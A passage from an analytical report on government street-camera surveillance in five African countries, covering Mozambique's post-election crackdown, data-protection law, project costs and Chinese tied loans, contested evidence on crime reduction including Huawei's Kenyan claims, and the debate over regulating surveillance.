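The votes and crime figures should come from before 2016, because cameras can raise recorded crime by letting police see more of it, and later votes can't have influenced earlier decisions. Official results may also be unreliable, since Nhanale and Nhamirre write that Mozambique's elections are widely regarded as "highly manipulated". Independent counts from polling stations would be safer where they exist. The government could make this analysis possible by publishing a list of camera sites, which would reveal little because anyone can already see the poles.

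### The protests after the 2024 election

The electoral authorities declared Frelimo's Daniel Chapo the winner of the presidential election of 9 October 2024. His main rival, Venâncio Mondlane, claimed victory himself. On 19 October, gunmen in Maputo killed Mondlane's lawyer, Elvino Dias, and Paulo Guambe, an official of Podemos, the party backing Mondlane. Months of protests followed. Security forces used lethal force and arrested protesters arbitrarily, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Mozambique* (2026).

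There is no documented case of police finding a protester through the street cameras. RFI's *Mozambique police accused of using spy networks to pursue government critics*, part of an investigation based on nearly 100 interviews, describes phone surveillance and informers instead. Amilcar Francisco, an activist in the opposition party Anamola, said men forced him into an unmarked car and beat him with iron bars. He recognised one of the men as a member of Sernic, the criminal investigation service, and believed somebody in his own party had betrayed him.

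An old and efficient system supports informers. Residents who move house must tell a neighbourhood chief where they are going and why, according to Carlos Quembo, an Amnesty International researcher. Several sources told the investigators that these chiefs always come from Frelimo, and one chief admitted sometimes passing information to the authorities.

The government has also tightened SIM card registration, which it first required in 2010 after people used text messages to help organise protests. A 2023 decree required registration of the subscriber and the phone as well as the card, and biometric registration began in 2024, at least a few months before the election. The telecommunications regulator said it wanted to be sure that "we are able to track" every user, according to Nhanale and Nhamirre.

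The state had less need for cameras in any case. Amnesty International's *Protest Under Attack* (2025) investigated abuses by security forces in and near Maputo and in two places in Niassa province, which is more than 1,000 km north of the capital and far outside the ZTE network. Amnesty also examined whether internet providers had blocked access to information during the protests. It wrote to the authorities and four companies, but none had replied by the time it published the report.

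Maputo's mayor, Rasaque Manhique, named five of the city's seven districts as the worst affected by early November, and said that KaMaxaquene had seen the most violence (AIM's *Edil de Maputo, Rasaque Manhique, nas celebrações do 137º aniversário da cidade* (2024)). Because the other two districts are across the bay and on an island, his list is weak evidence of where the opposition is strong. But it shows that the unrest reached well beyond the central avenues, where most of the named cameras are.

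If someone had repaired the cameras, police could have watched the marches live or searched the recordings afterwards. With 90 days of storage, footage of the first protests on 21 October would have disappeared around 19 January 2025 unless somebody saved it.

Unidentified gunmen, some in security force uniforms, shot dead at least ten opposition officials between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch. The cameras might have been just as useful against these killers, but an older case gives reason to doubt that the authorities would have followed up on the footage. After the businessman Américo Sebastião disappeared in 2016, somebody used his bank card for nearly ten days, and police obtained bank camera footage that could have identified the people using it. A Portuguese judicial source told the investigation involving RFI that Mozambican authorities never followed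 up with Portuguese police.

### What the law protects

Article 71 of Mozambique's 2004 constitution forbids computerised records of identifiable people's political convictions, party membership, religion or private life. It also gives people the right to see and correct data about themselves, and bars third parties from personal databases unless a law or a court allows access. A watchlist of opposition activists would be very hard to reconcile with this article. Ordinary street video probably isn't a record of anyone's politics until someone uses it to list who attended a march.

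The rules on interception contradict each other. The 2016 telecommunications law requires a criminal court's approval, but the intelligence service's own regulation requires companies to let the service install interception equipment. Nhanale and Nhamirre read the regulation as also giving the service unrestricted access to the companies' customer data. Neither the law nor the regulation covers street cameras. Franze and his colleagues want more cameras, and the first need they list is a law on who may see the recordings.

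The constitution leaves the details of data protection to ordinary law. Mozambique has ratified the Malabo Convention, an African Union treaty that requires its members to pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority to enforce it. After the move to biometric SIM registration, Nhanale and Nhamirre found that the country still had no such law. Nhamirre told RFI in 2026 that data protection was "extremely weak". It is unconfirmed whether parliament has passed a general law since then. Without one, a person in Maputo who thinks the state has misused a recording can cite Article 71 in court, but has no specialised regulator to investigate who holds the footage.

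## Costs, camera numbers and loans compared

The IDS researchers found costs totalling $722 million for Kenya, Uganda, Senegal and Mozambique, but no figure for Rwanda. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists their figures by country. Figures marked "IDS" in the table below come from that list. Everything else, including all the dates, suppliers and funding sources, comes from other reporting.

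| Country | First installation | Main suppliers | Cameras | Known cost | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2014–2015 | Safaricom, with Huawei | IDS: 2,000. Elsewhere: 1,800 | IDS: $219 million. Elsewhere: $169 million before tax | Safaricom paid first, then the government repaid it |
| Uganda | 2018 | Huawei | IDS: 5,000. Elsewhere: 5,552 planned | IDS: $189 million. Elsewhere: $126.2 million | Loan led by Standard Chartered, plus government money |
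| Rwanda | About 2019 | Unclear: accounts name both AOS and Huawei | IDS: 849. Elsewhere: 349 planned | IDS: no figure. Elsewhere: $5.8 million requested for the 349 | Not known, though officials asked for money from the national budget |
| Senegal | Between 2019 and 2021 | Huawei | IDS: 500. Elsewhere: "nearly 500" | IDS: $167 million. Elsewhere: no figure for the cameras alone | China Eximbank loan and a Chinese grant |
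| Mozambique | 2016 | ZTE | IDS: 450. Elsewhere: 450 | IDS: $147 million. Elsewhere: $140 million contract | China Eximbank loan |

The researchers' figure of 849 cameras for Rwanda is exactly 500 more than the 349 planned in 2018, so they probably included a later batch of 500. That batch may be the police speed cameras, which number in the hundreds.

In April 2019 a committee told Ugandan MPs that the project would have 5,552 cameras, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Official Report of the proceedings of Parliament* (2019). Unwanted Witness's two figures for January 2022 add up to the same total, so its figure of 2,319 cameras for towns, highways and borders was probably the number planned, not the number installed. If workers had installed 83% of those 2,319, Uganda had about 5,160 cameras in all, close to the IDS figure.

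### What the totals include

The researchers' total of 35,542 cameras covers ten countries, because they had no number for Zimbabwe. The total is less exact than it looks, since all the national figures except those for Rwanda (849) and Mauritius (4,143) are round numbers. The five countries in this report have 8,799 cameras, about a quarter of the total, and more than half of those 8,799 are in Uganda.

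The nine costs on Ozibo's list add up to $1.926 billion, which is $174 million less than the reported $2.1 billion. The institute's press release, carried by IPS, gives a total of at least $2 billion, which is closer to the list's total but still higher. The $174 million difference may be spending that the researchers couldn't assign to a country, or it may be a mistake.

The researchers call their total a minimum, but some of the national figures include a lot besides cameras. Senegal's $167 million is almost certainly the 1.05 billion yuan loan described in AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan*. The loan was worth about $167 million when the two sides signed it in February 2018. AidData, an American university research group that tracks Chinese lending, found that it paid for all five parts of Smart Senegal, so the cameras account for only some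 of that sum.

Senegal's $167 million also excludes some funding. China gave a further 200 million yuan (about $32 million) for the same programme, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides RMB 200 million grant in 2018*. The figure also excludes the two later loans from the West African Development Bank, worth about $118 million together, which paid for police cameras and radios.

Mozambique's $147 million has the first of these problems because the loan behind it paid for a centre to intercept phone and internet traffic as well as the 450 cameras, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $149.4 million loan for National Command Information Network Project*. The $2.1 billion is therefore a reasonable minimum for projects that included street surveillance, but spending on the surveillance itself could be higher or lower.

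### The average of $240 million

The researchers wrote that the countries had "each spent an average of US$240 million", and ADF repeated this as an average for all 11. The figure can't be an average for all 11, because their total spending would then be $2.64 billion.

| Total | Countries | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $2.1 billion, as reported | All 11 | $191 million |
| $2.1 billion, as reported | The nine with a cost | $233 million |
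| $1.926 billion, from the list | The nine with a cost | $214 million |
| $1.916 billion, from the list without Zimbabwe | Eight | $239.5 million |

The last row fits best. The researchers seem to have left out Algeria and Rwanda, which have no cost figure, and Zimbabwe, which spent only $10 million and has no camera count. Leaving out Zimbabwe, the smallest buyer, raises the average.

Even for those eight countries, $240 million is a poor guide to a typical purchase, because Nigeria and Mauritius account for nearly half the money. None of the four countries here with a known cost spent that much. Uganda, at $189 million, is in the middle of the nine.

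### Cost per camera

Dividing cost by cameras gives wildly different results.

| Country and source of the cost | Cost | Cameras | Cost per camera | What else the money paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2018 budget request (not IDS) | $5.8 million | 349 | $17,000 | Poles, towers, power and fibre |
| Uganda, loan request (not IDS) | $126.2 million | 5,000 | $25,000 | Command centres and communications |
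| Uganda, IDS | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 | Not known |
| Kenya, contract before tax (not IDS) | $169 million | 1,800 | $94,000 | Police 4G network, radios and five years' support |
| Kenya, IDS | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 | Probably the same, plus tax |
| Mozambique, IDS | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 | Phone and internet interception |
| Senegal, IDS | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 | Undersea cable, Wi-Fi, schools and public service offices |

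Senegal's project cost 13 times as much per camera as Uganda's, but these figures are based on the price of each whole project, and the cameras may be a small part of it. Uganda's spending also covered software and training. In Kenya, the 80 police base stations would have cost the same if Safaricom had installed half as many cameras.

Small networks look expensive for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command centre and its network cost $50 million and each camera adds $5,000. A city with 500 cameras would pay $105,000 per camera and a city with 5,000 would pay $15,000, even though both bought the same equipment at the same prices.

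The Ugandan figures also come from different years. The $126.2 million is a 2018 budget, while the IDS camera numbers are for 2025. The figure of $25,000 per camera is too low if the government bought some of the 5,000 cameras with other money, and may be too low if it spent more than planned on the original order.

It isn't clear why the IDS cost for Uganda is $63 million higher than the one the government gave Parliament. MPs received two loan agreements in 2019, one for $104 million and one for $86 million, which add up to $190 million. But the opposition MP Allan Ssewanyana understood the $86 million as what would remain of the $104 million after deductions. If the researchers added the two, they may have counted most of the loan twice, or they may have included interest instead. The committee that examined the loan couldn't settle questions like this because it didn't get all the documents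 and most of the project was classified.

A proper comparison would need the itemised price lists from the contracts. Governments could publish camera prices without revealing where the cameras are.

### Tied loans

A borrower must spend a tied loan on goods and services from the lender's country. Semafor reported an example from the IDS researchers, a $250 million loan from China Eximbank. With loans like this, the bank often pays the supplier directly as the work progresses, so the money may never leave China. The government gets the equipment and owes the bank $250 million plus interest. If it later finds cheaper cameras in South Korea, it can't use the loan to buy them.

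In return, the borrower usually gets a low interest rate. AidData assumes Senegal pays 2% over 20 years, with no repayment of principal for the first five. On those terms, the $104 million Uganda wanted to borrow would cost about $27 million in interest. At the 8% reported for Uganda's commercial loan, interest would be about $67 million. The junior finance minister, David Bahati, told MPs the rate was 5%, which would reduce the interest to about $42 million, but Uganda also had to pay for insurance.

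AidData classes China Eximbank as a state-owned policy bank, which lends to carry out government policy. The China analyst Henry Tugendhat said in the South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* that the bank has a mandate to promote Chinese industry abroad. It can therefore accept a lower return than a private bank would, since a Chinese company also gets an order from the loan.

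Two of the five countries, Senegal and Mozambique, had loans of this kind for their cameras. Senegal drew all of its loan in 2019 and 2020, and Huawei did the work. The finance ministry also records a $150 million Eximbank loan for Smart Senegal from August 2018. AidData couldn't tell whether this was the same loan. If it wasn't, the programme cost nearly twice as much. Mozambique ratified its $149.5 million loan in December 2014, for a project by ZTE. AidData didn't find the terms of either loan, so the condition to buy Chinese equipment is an inference, but a fairly safe one because Eximbank's concessional loans normally require a Chinese contractor.

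Sources disagree about who financed Kenya's Huawei cameras. Jili (2026) writes in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that Eximbank did, through concessional lending, but the Kenyan evidence is against this. According to Nation's *Safaricom to face MPs over Sh15bn security contract*, Safaricom was to raise the whole amount itself, and Business Daily found the Treasury's first repayment in documents given to Parliament.

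Jili may have been thinking of Huawei's project at Konza, the new technology city. That project did have a Chinese concessional loan and included a safe city system, according to Data Center Dynamics. So Kenya probably bought some surveillance equipment with a tied loan, but not the police network in Nairobi and Mombasa. AidData's *Chinese Government provides $100 million grant for CCTV Installation Project* also lists a reported Chinese grant in 2012 for cameras from another company, Nanjing Les.

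No Chinese bank is known to have lent for Uganda's cameras. Bahati told MPs that the government went to Standard Chartered because the World Bank and "EXIM Bank" didn't finance projects of this kind. If he meant China Eximbank, he was wrong, since it had lent for Mozambique's cameras in 2014 and for Senegal's 14 months before he spoke. An MP asked which banks were lending alongside Standard Chartered, but the ministers didn't answer.

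Uganda's loan still resembled a tied loan, because the Chinese state company that insured it exists to support Chinese exports. If the government had bought from a non-Chinese supplier, it would probably have lost the insurance, and perhaps the loan. There is no evidence that Rwanda borrowed for its system.

### How much of this is about China

The researchers' title includes the phrase "Chinese AI Surveillance", which puts the supplier at the centre. American policy researchers often focus on the supplier too. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Huawei as a state-owned company that offers African governments both equipment and financing, but AidData lists Huawei as private and ZTE as state-owned. Whoever owns the supplier, a government that buys the whole package comes to depend on one company for spare parts, software updates and trained engineers.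 DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) also describes a risk of backdoors, hidden ways into the system that somebody could use to spy on the buyer.

Senegal is the best example of this dependence among the five. Its new government wanted more national control over technology and found an African lender for its next cameras, but it still bought from Huawei. New equipment has to work with the old, and the police already knew Huawei's system.

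In Mozambique, the supplier, ZTE, agreed to pay the Guebuza family's company $11.2 million to "pressure the Government of Mozambique to accept the project" and secure the loan. After Mozambique ran into a debt crisis, China agreed in 2018 to delay the start of repayments on $2.02 billion in loans, but didn't lower the interest. By 2019, police were saying that the cameras didn't work.

Bulelani Jili thinks governments buy these systems because they want an affordable, immediate response to crime, terrorism and weak police forces, and want the public to see them acting. He thinks people who warn about China overlook these reasons. Most of these governments don't want to side with either Washington or Beijing, and prefer to choose from several countries' technologies. American warnings sound to them like great-power rivalry, particularly since Western companies and security agencies have long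 been part of the spyware trade.

Jili could have used Uganda's 2019 loan debate as an example. Obiga Kania, the junior internal affairs minister, told MPs that the Americans had tried to turn the British against Huawei and that the British had refused because its work was so good. He was using the American warning to advertise the company. (In July 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.)

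The five countries have also bought from outside China. Uganda chose a Russian company for its number plates, Mozambique borrowed from South Korea for its later police project, and a South Korean affiliate installed cameras in Kigali. According to Ozibo, South Korea and Russia each supplied three of the 11 countries. If Chinese companies stopped selling to them, these governments could probably find other cameras, but they might not get such cheap loans.

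But governments do not always choose among the world's many sellers. Kenya, Uganda and Mozambique all picked their camera contractors without open competition, and a tied loan rules out other countries' companies from the start. Jili accepts much of this, writing that packages combining finance, equipment and maintenance limit how governments choose and control the technology. In 2023 he warned against romanticising African governments' freedom to decide, and the subtitle of his *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* refers to the "leasing of African sovereignty".

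His argument is strongest on political abuse, because Ugandan police decided to search for protesters in 2020 and could have done it with Korean cameras. A ban on Huawei would have changed who might have had a backdoor into the system, but not how the police wanted to use it.

Governments also depend on suppliers that aren't Chinese. The Russian company behind Uganda's number plates owns the software until its contract ends. The clearest threat to switch off a system in any of the five countries came from Safaricom. Kenya's budget committee said the company had signalled that it would disable the police network over unpaid bills, according to Money in Africa. By June 2019 the government had paid about KSh 10.2 billion of the KSh 14.9 billion it owed. After another payment in 2020 it still owed about KSh 3.2 billion, according to Billionaires.Africa.

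## Evidence on crime and the argument over new laws

The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime, according to IPS. They found few prosecutions in court records that had been secured with footage. But Roberts told the magazine Jeune Afrique in May 2026 that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness", ADF reported. If so, the cameras may have had an effect that nobody recorded, and governments spent a great deal of money without checking what they got for it.

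The small number of prosecutions doesn't prove much either. Footage may lead detectives to a suspect who confesses, so prosecutors never need to show it in court. Cases are also slow to reach court. Mike Chibita, then Uganda's chief prosecutor, told Reuters in 2019 that it took an average of four years to get a hearing, according to BusinessLIVE. At that pace, a robbery filmed in 2022 would reach court around the time the IDS report came out. Any crimes that cameras deter also produce no prosecutions.

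Terrorist attacks are too rare for a city to learn much from its own record about whether cameras prevent them. A city that suffers one major attack every six years on average has about a 43% chance of going the next five years without one, even if its cameras prevent none.

### What studies in richer countries found

After cameras go up, crime may fall for other reasons, such as extra patrols. Researchers therefore compare the change near the cameras with the change in similar places without them. In an invented example, robberies fall from 1,000 to 780 a year at junctions with cameras and from 1,000 to 900 at similar junctions without them. Since 780 is about 13% less than 900, the cameras seem to have cut robberies by about 13%, not 22%.

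*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the best review of this research, combined 76 studies, mostly from Britain and the United States, and also found an average reduction in crime of about 13%. Crime fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas. Cameras worked better when somebody watched them live and when the authorities combined them with other measures, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Surveillance for Crime Prevention*. The 51% that a company installing cameras in Kigali advertised is about four times the average. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on development, rates its confidence in the review as "Low", so even the average is uncertain.

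The car park results may not carry over to African streets. A car park has few entrances and often has good lighting, and its main crime is theft of and from cars. An attendant may be a minute away. On an open street in Kampala, a gunman on a motorcycle can be gone before a patrol sets out. Kampala also has too few operators to monitor many cameras live. *Private security and Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) surveillance*, a companion review (Welsh, Piza and colleagues, 2019), covered Europe, North America and East Asia but not Africa.

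The effect could also be larger in Africa. A police spokesman told Reuters that Ugandan investigations relied heavily on interviewing witnesses. A recording might therefore add more there than in a country with many detectives and forensic laboratories.

A 13% fall is easy to miss where counts are low. In a district with about 100 robberies a year, chance typically changes the count by about 14 from one year to the next, so a fall of 13 would not stand out. With 5,000 robberies, chance changes the count by about 100, and a fall of 650 would be obvious.

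### Figures that would settle the question

To show whether the cameras affected crime, each government would have to publish where they are, when they were working, and how many crimes police recorded on those streets and on similar streets without cameras, before and after installation. The most useful comparison differs by country.

| Country | What the government would have to publish | What researchers could then compare |
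|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Crime by police station in Nairobi and Mombasa since about 2010 | Areas with and without cameras, before and after May 2015 |
| Uganda | The date each police division's cameras went live, and all later breakdowns | Divisions that got cameras early and late, and crime while cameras were out of order |
| Rwanda | Installation dates for Kigali's cameras, and crime at each junction | Junctions with cameras and similar junctions without them |
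| Senegal | The date each of the 13 cities got its cameras, and crime by city | Those cities and similar towns without cameras |
| Mozambique | Which of the 450 cameras worked, and when | Kidnappings near working and broken cameras, if enough ever worked |

Prosecutors would also have to count the cases in which they used footage and compare their conviction rate with that of similar cases without footage. Surveys of victims would help too, because people may report more crimes if they expect the police to have a recording.

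### Huawei's claims about Kenya

Huawei claimed in a 2016 press release that crime had fallen by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the areas its Kenyan system covered, citing the Kenya Police annual report. That October, a Huawei executive said at a company summit in Nairobi that initial figures showed the city's crime rate had fallen by as much as 60% in the last year (Gibson 2016, *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities*). He may have been referring to a later 12-month period than the one in the press release.

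Police statistics don't support the 46% fall in crime that Huawei claimed. CSIS's *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”* (2019) found that the police had reported a smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed. The national statistics bureau counted 7,434 crimes there that year, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. Huawei has since removed the claim from its website, Coda Story reported.

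The timing also makes such a large fall unlikely. The system went live in May 2015, so it could not have affected crime for at least the first four months of the year. If crime stayed at its 2014 rate until then, it would have had to fall by roughly 70% to 80% for the rest of the year to bring the annual total down by 46%.

Huawei's figure covers only the areas with cameras, while the police figures cover whole cities, so crime could have fallen sharply on a few streets, perhaps because thieves moved elsewhere. Nobody can rule this out without figures for those streets, but it would be a much smaller achievement than Huawei implied.

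The later rise doesn't prove that the cameras failed, because crime might have risen further without them. *Nairobi's Watchful Eyes* (Uhuru, 2023) cites a 14.4% increase in reported crime in 2021, which calls for the same caution. The comparison year, 2020, was the first of the pandemic, when a curfew kept people at home.

Huawei has made even less credible claims elsewhere. CSIS found a company presentation that claimed citizen satisfaction had risen from 60.2% to 98.3% in an unnamed "XX Safe City".

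### What Ugandan police have counted

Uganda's police usually report how many successes the cameras have had, but not how many cases they failed to help with. In 2019 a spokeswoman listed 48 incidents in four parts of Kampala (Nile Post, *Police record success stories from CCTV cameras as installation works reach 60%*). In 2021 police said the cameras had helped them recover 600 vehicles in two months (Nile Post, *Police use CCTV cameras to recover 600 vehicles in two months*).

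The broadest count comes from the Uganda Police Force (2026), which wrote in a January statement celebrating 40 years of rule by Museveni's party that the national camera system had supported 2,121 investigations. The statement didn't give the period or the number of convictions. The investigations would amount to about 1% of the crimes police recorded in 2025 if they all took place that year, or about 0.14% of recorded crimes if they go back to 2019. The savings a minister promised MPs in 2019 were based on 100,000 cases a year, far more than the police total over either period. That total is also hard to reconcile with the recovery of 600 vehicles in two months, unless police don't count most recoveries as investigations.

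Police said that the vehicle-tracking system, ITMS, had helped them return more than 50 stolen vehicles and motorcycles in 2025, according to The Observer. They also used it to follow a car linked to the murder of the businessman Anthony Mutinisa, and arrested two suspects. The murder case is better evidence than a total, because the suspects' lawyers can challenge the tracking records in court.

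### Uganda's falling crime figures

Recorded crime in Uganda fell from 228,074 cases in 2023 to 218,715 in 2024, according to the *Annual Crime Report 2024* (2025) page of Uganda's Ministry of Finance. In 2025 it fell another 10.2% to 196,405, and homicides fell by 21%, according to the ministry's *Annual Crime Report 2025* (2026) page. allAfrica's *Crime Drops By 10.2 Percent, Says Police* (2026) reported that the police chief, Abas Byakagaba, listed cameras among several causes, along with a clearer chain of command and more officers in rural areas.

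Cameras are unlikely to be the main reason crime fell. Domestic violence dropped by 12.2% and economic and corruption cases by 12.1%, both more than crime overall, and street cameras can do little about either. Assaults fell by 10.8%. Policing may have improved generally, or fewer victims may have gone to the police.

Crime also rose while the cameras were in place. Police recorded more thefts, robberies and break-ins in 2023 than in 2019, according to Afrobarometer's *Ugandans applaud government efforts on crime but worry about safety*. Aggravated robbery rose by 18.4% in 2023 alone, according to Daily Monitor's *Rise in crime worries Ugandans*. These figures are national, but most of the cameras are in Kampala. 256 Business News' *Expanded policing and surveillance drive 10pc drop in crime* gives a 2025 total of 195,764 cases for greater Kampala, but this figure is probably mislabelled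 because it is so close to the national total.

The cameras haven't always worked, either. In September 2024 Museveni asked the police technology chief, Felix Baryamwisaki, why the cameras could see only by day. Daily Monitor's *Museveni laments failures in his anti-crime strategy* reports Baryamwisaki's reply that "management issues" had cut the system from 95% to about 60% of its capacity, but it was back online. New streetlights had helped in towns, but on unlit roads the cameras could see only 20 to 30 metres. If police published which cameras failed and when, researchers could check whether crime rose near them.

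### A study of Kampala, and the doubts of investigators

Roberts's remark is not quite right if he meant to include academics. In *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, Kyakulumbye, Waiswa and colleagues tried to measure whether Kampala's cameras had reduced crime and helped police solve more of it. Their published summary reports more investigations, convictions and vehicle recoveries, but gives no result on whether crime fell.

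The comparison also has serious problems. The summary describes it inconsistently, in one part as between places in Kampala with and without cameras, and in another as between Kampala and the Jinja region. Police began installing cameras in other towns in January 2020, so Jinja may have had some during the period studied. Uganda's pandemic lockdowns also fell in the "after" years, 2020 and 2021, and changed crime everywhere. Car theft reports rose after the plate readers arrived, possibly because more owners thought it worth telling the police.

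Herbert Karugaba, a Ugandan police investigator for 17 years who later investigated war crimes for the UN, told Reuters in 2019 that the cameras were "money down the drain". He thought the quality of the officers mattered more. At the time, Uganda had about 400 prosecutors for 42 million people, and exhibits rotted while cases waited. When prosecutors produced a bloodstained shirt at one murder trial, it crumbled into dust and mould. Police can also lose or alter camera recordings. *An Improved Systematic Management Model for CCTV Footage in Police Criminal Investigations* (2022), based on interviews with Ugandan police camera staff and investigators, found that police did not audit the system adequately. A defence lawyer could use that to question whether footage was genuine.

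### What the researchers want governments to do

The IDS researchers want laws written specifically for cameras in public places. According to Biometric Update, they want these laws to define what the cameras are for, limit how long technology companies keep the data, and require a judge's permission for certain kinds of monitoring. They also want independent oversight bodies, open procurement, an easy way to seek redress for errors or abuse, and contracts that limit the sharing of data abroad. In his CIVICUS interview, Wakabi called for an independent human rights assessment before any new system. He also called for exporting countries and donors to tighten controls on selling and financing the equipment.

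Open procurement would have let Uganda's MPs read the Huawei contract before voting for the loan. An assessment would be most useful in Kenya, before the government buys its face recognition system. Requiring a judge's permission would work for searches of old footage for one suspect, but no judge can approve every face that a live system scans. For live systems, the law would have to require police to get approval for the watchlist instead.

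### Could new laws make things worse?

Bulelani Jili, now an assistant professor at Georgetown University, warned that even introducing laws could be dangerous. According to CMS, he argued that governments often legitimise surveillance through laws that criminalise ordinary citizens.

As long as no law covers the cameras, a protester's lawyer can argue that police had no authority to use them. A government with a safe majority could end that argument by passing a law that lets police use face recognition to investigate any crime, with a judge's approval. If joining an unauthorised march is a crime, a judge who applies the law correctly may then have to approve a search for everyone who marched. If police had asked for a court order for the phone records of David Mokaya, the Kenyan student tried over a post about the president, they might well have got one.

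The researchers' own network also found that government surveillance in six countries, including Kenya and Senegal, violated existing law, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *State surveillance of citizens going unchecked across Africa* (2021).

In his 2023 report for DFRLab, Jili worried about the gap between the spread of these tools and "robust regulatory measures". But he doubts that passing a law will settle the matter. He thinks the harder problem is how a society balances security and civil liberties once its institutions depend on the technology.

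Wakabi gives the best reply in his interview, though he wasn't answering Jili. He wants a law that restricts face recognition rather than merely authorising it, with judges and MPs checking how police use it. He also says surveillance must be legal, necessary and proportionate, and a new statute can satisfy only the first condition. A government that had made a march illegal would still have to justify scanning the faces of everyone in the street.

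Having no law hasn't protected people either, since Ugandan police still searched for protesters in 2020. Kenyan police broke the rule on court orders, but because the rule existed, a magistrate could criticise them and Mokaya could sue.

Wakabi's argument is strongest in Kenya, where judges do rule against the government. It is much weaker in Rwanda, where a prosecutor rather than a judge issues interception warrants and few people dare to criticise the government. A camera law there could easily give the police the legitimacy Jili fears while barely restraining them.

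A strict test of necessity would also require governments to produce the missing crime figures, because they can hardly show that cameras are necessary without showing that they work. Parliaments could write this into law by making police permission to use face recognition expire after a few years unless an independent evaluation finds a clear benefit.
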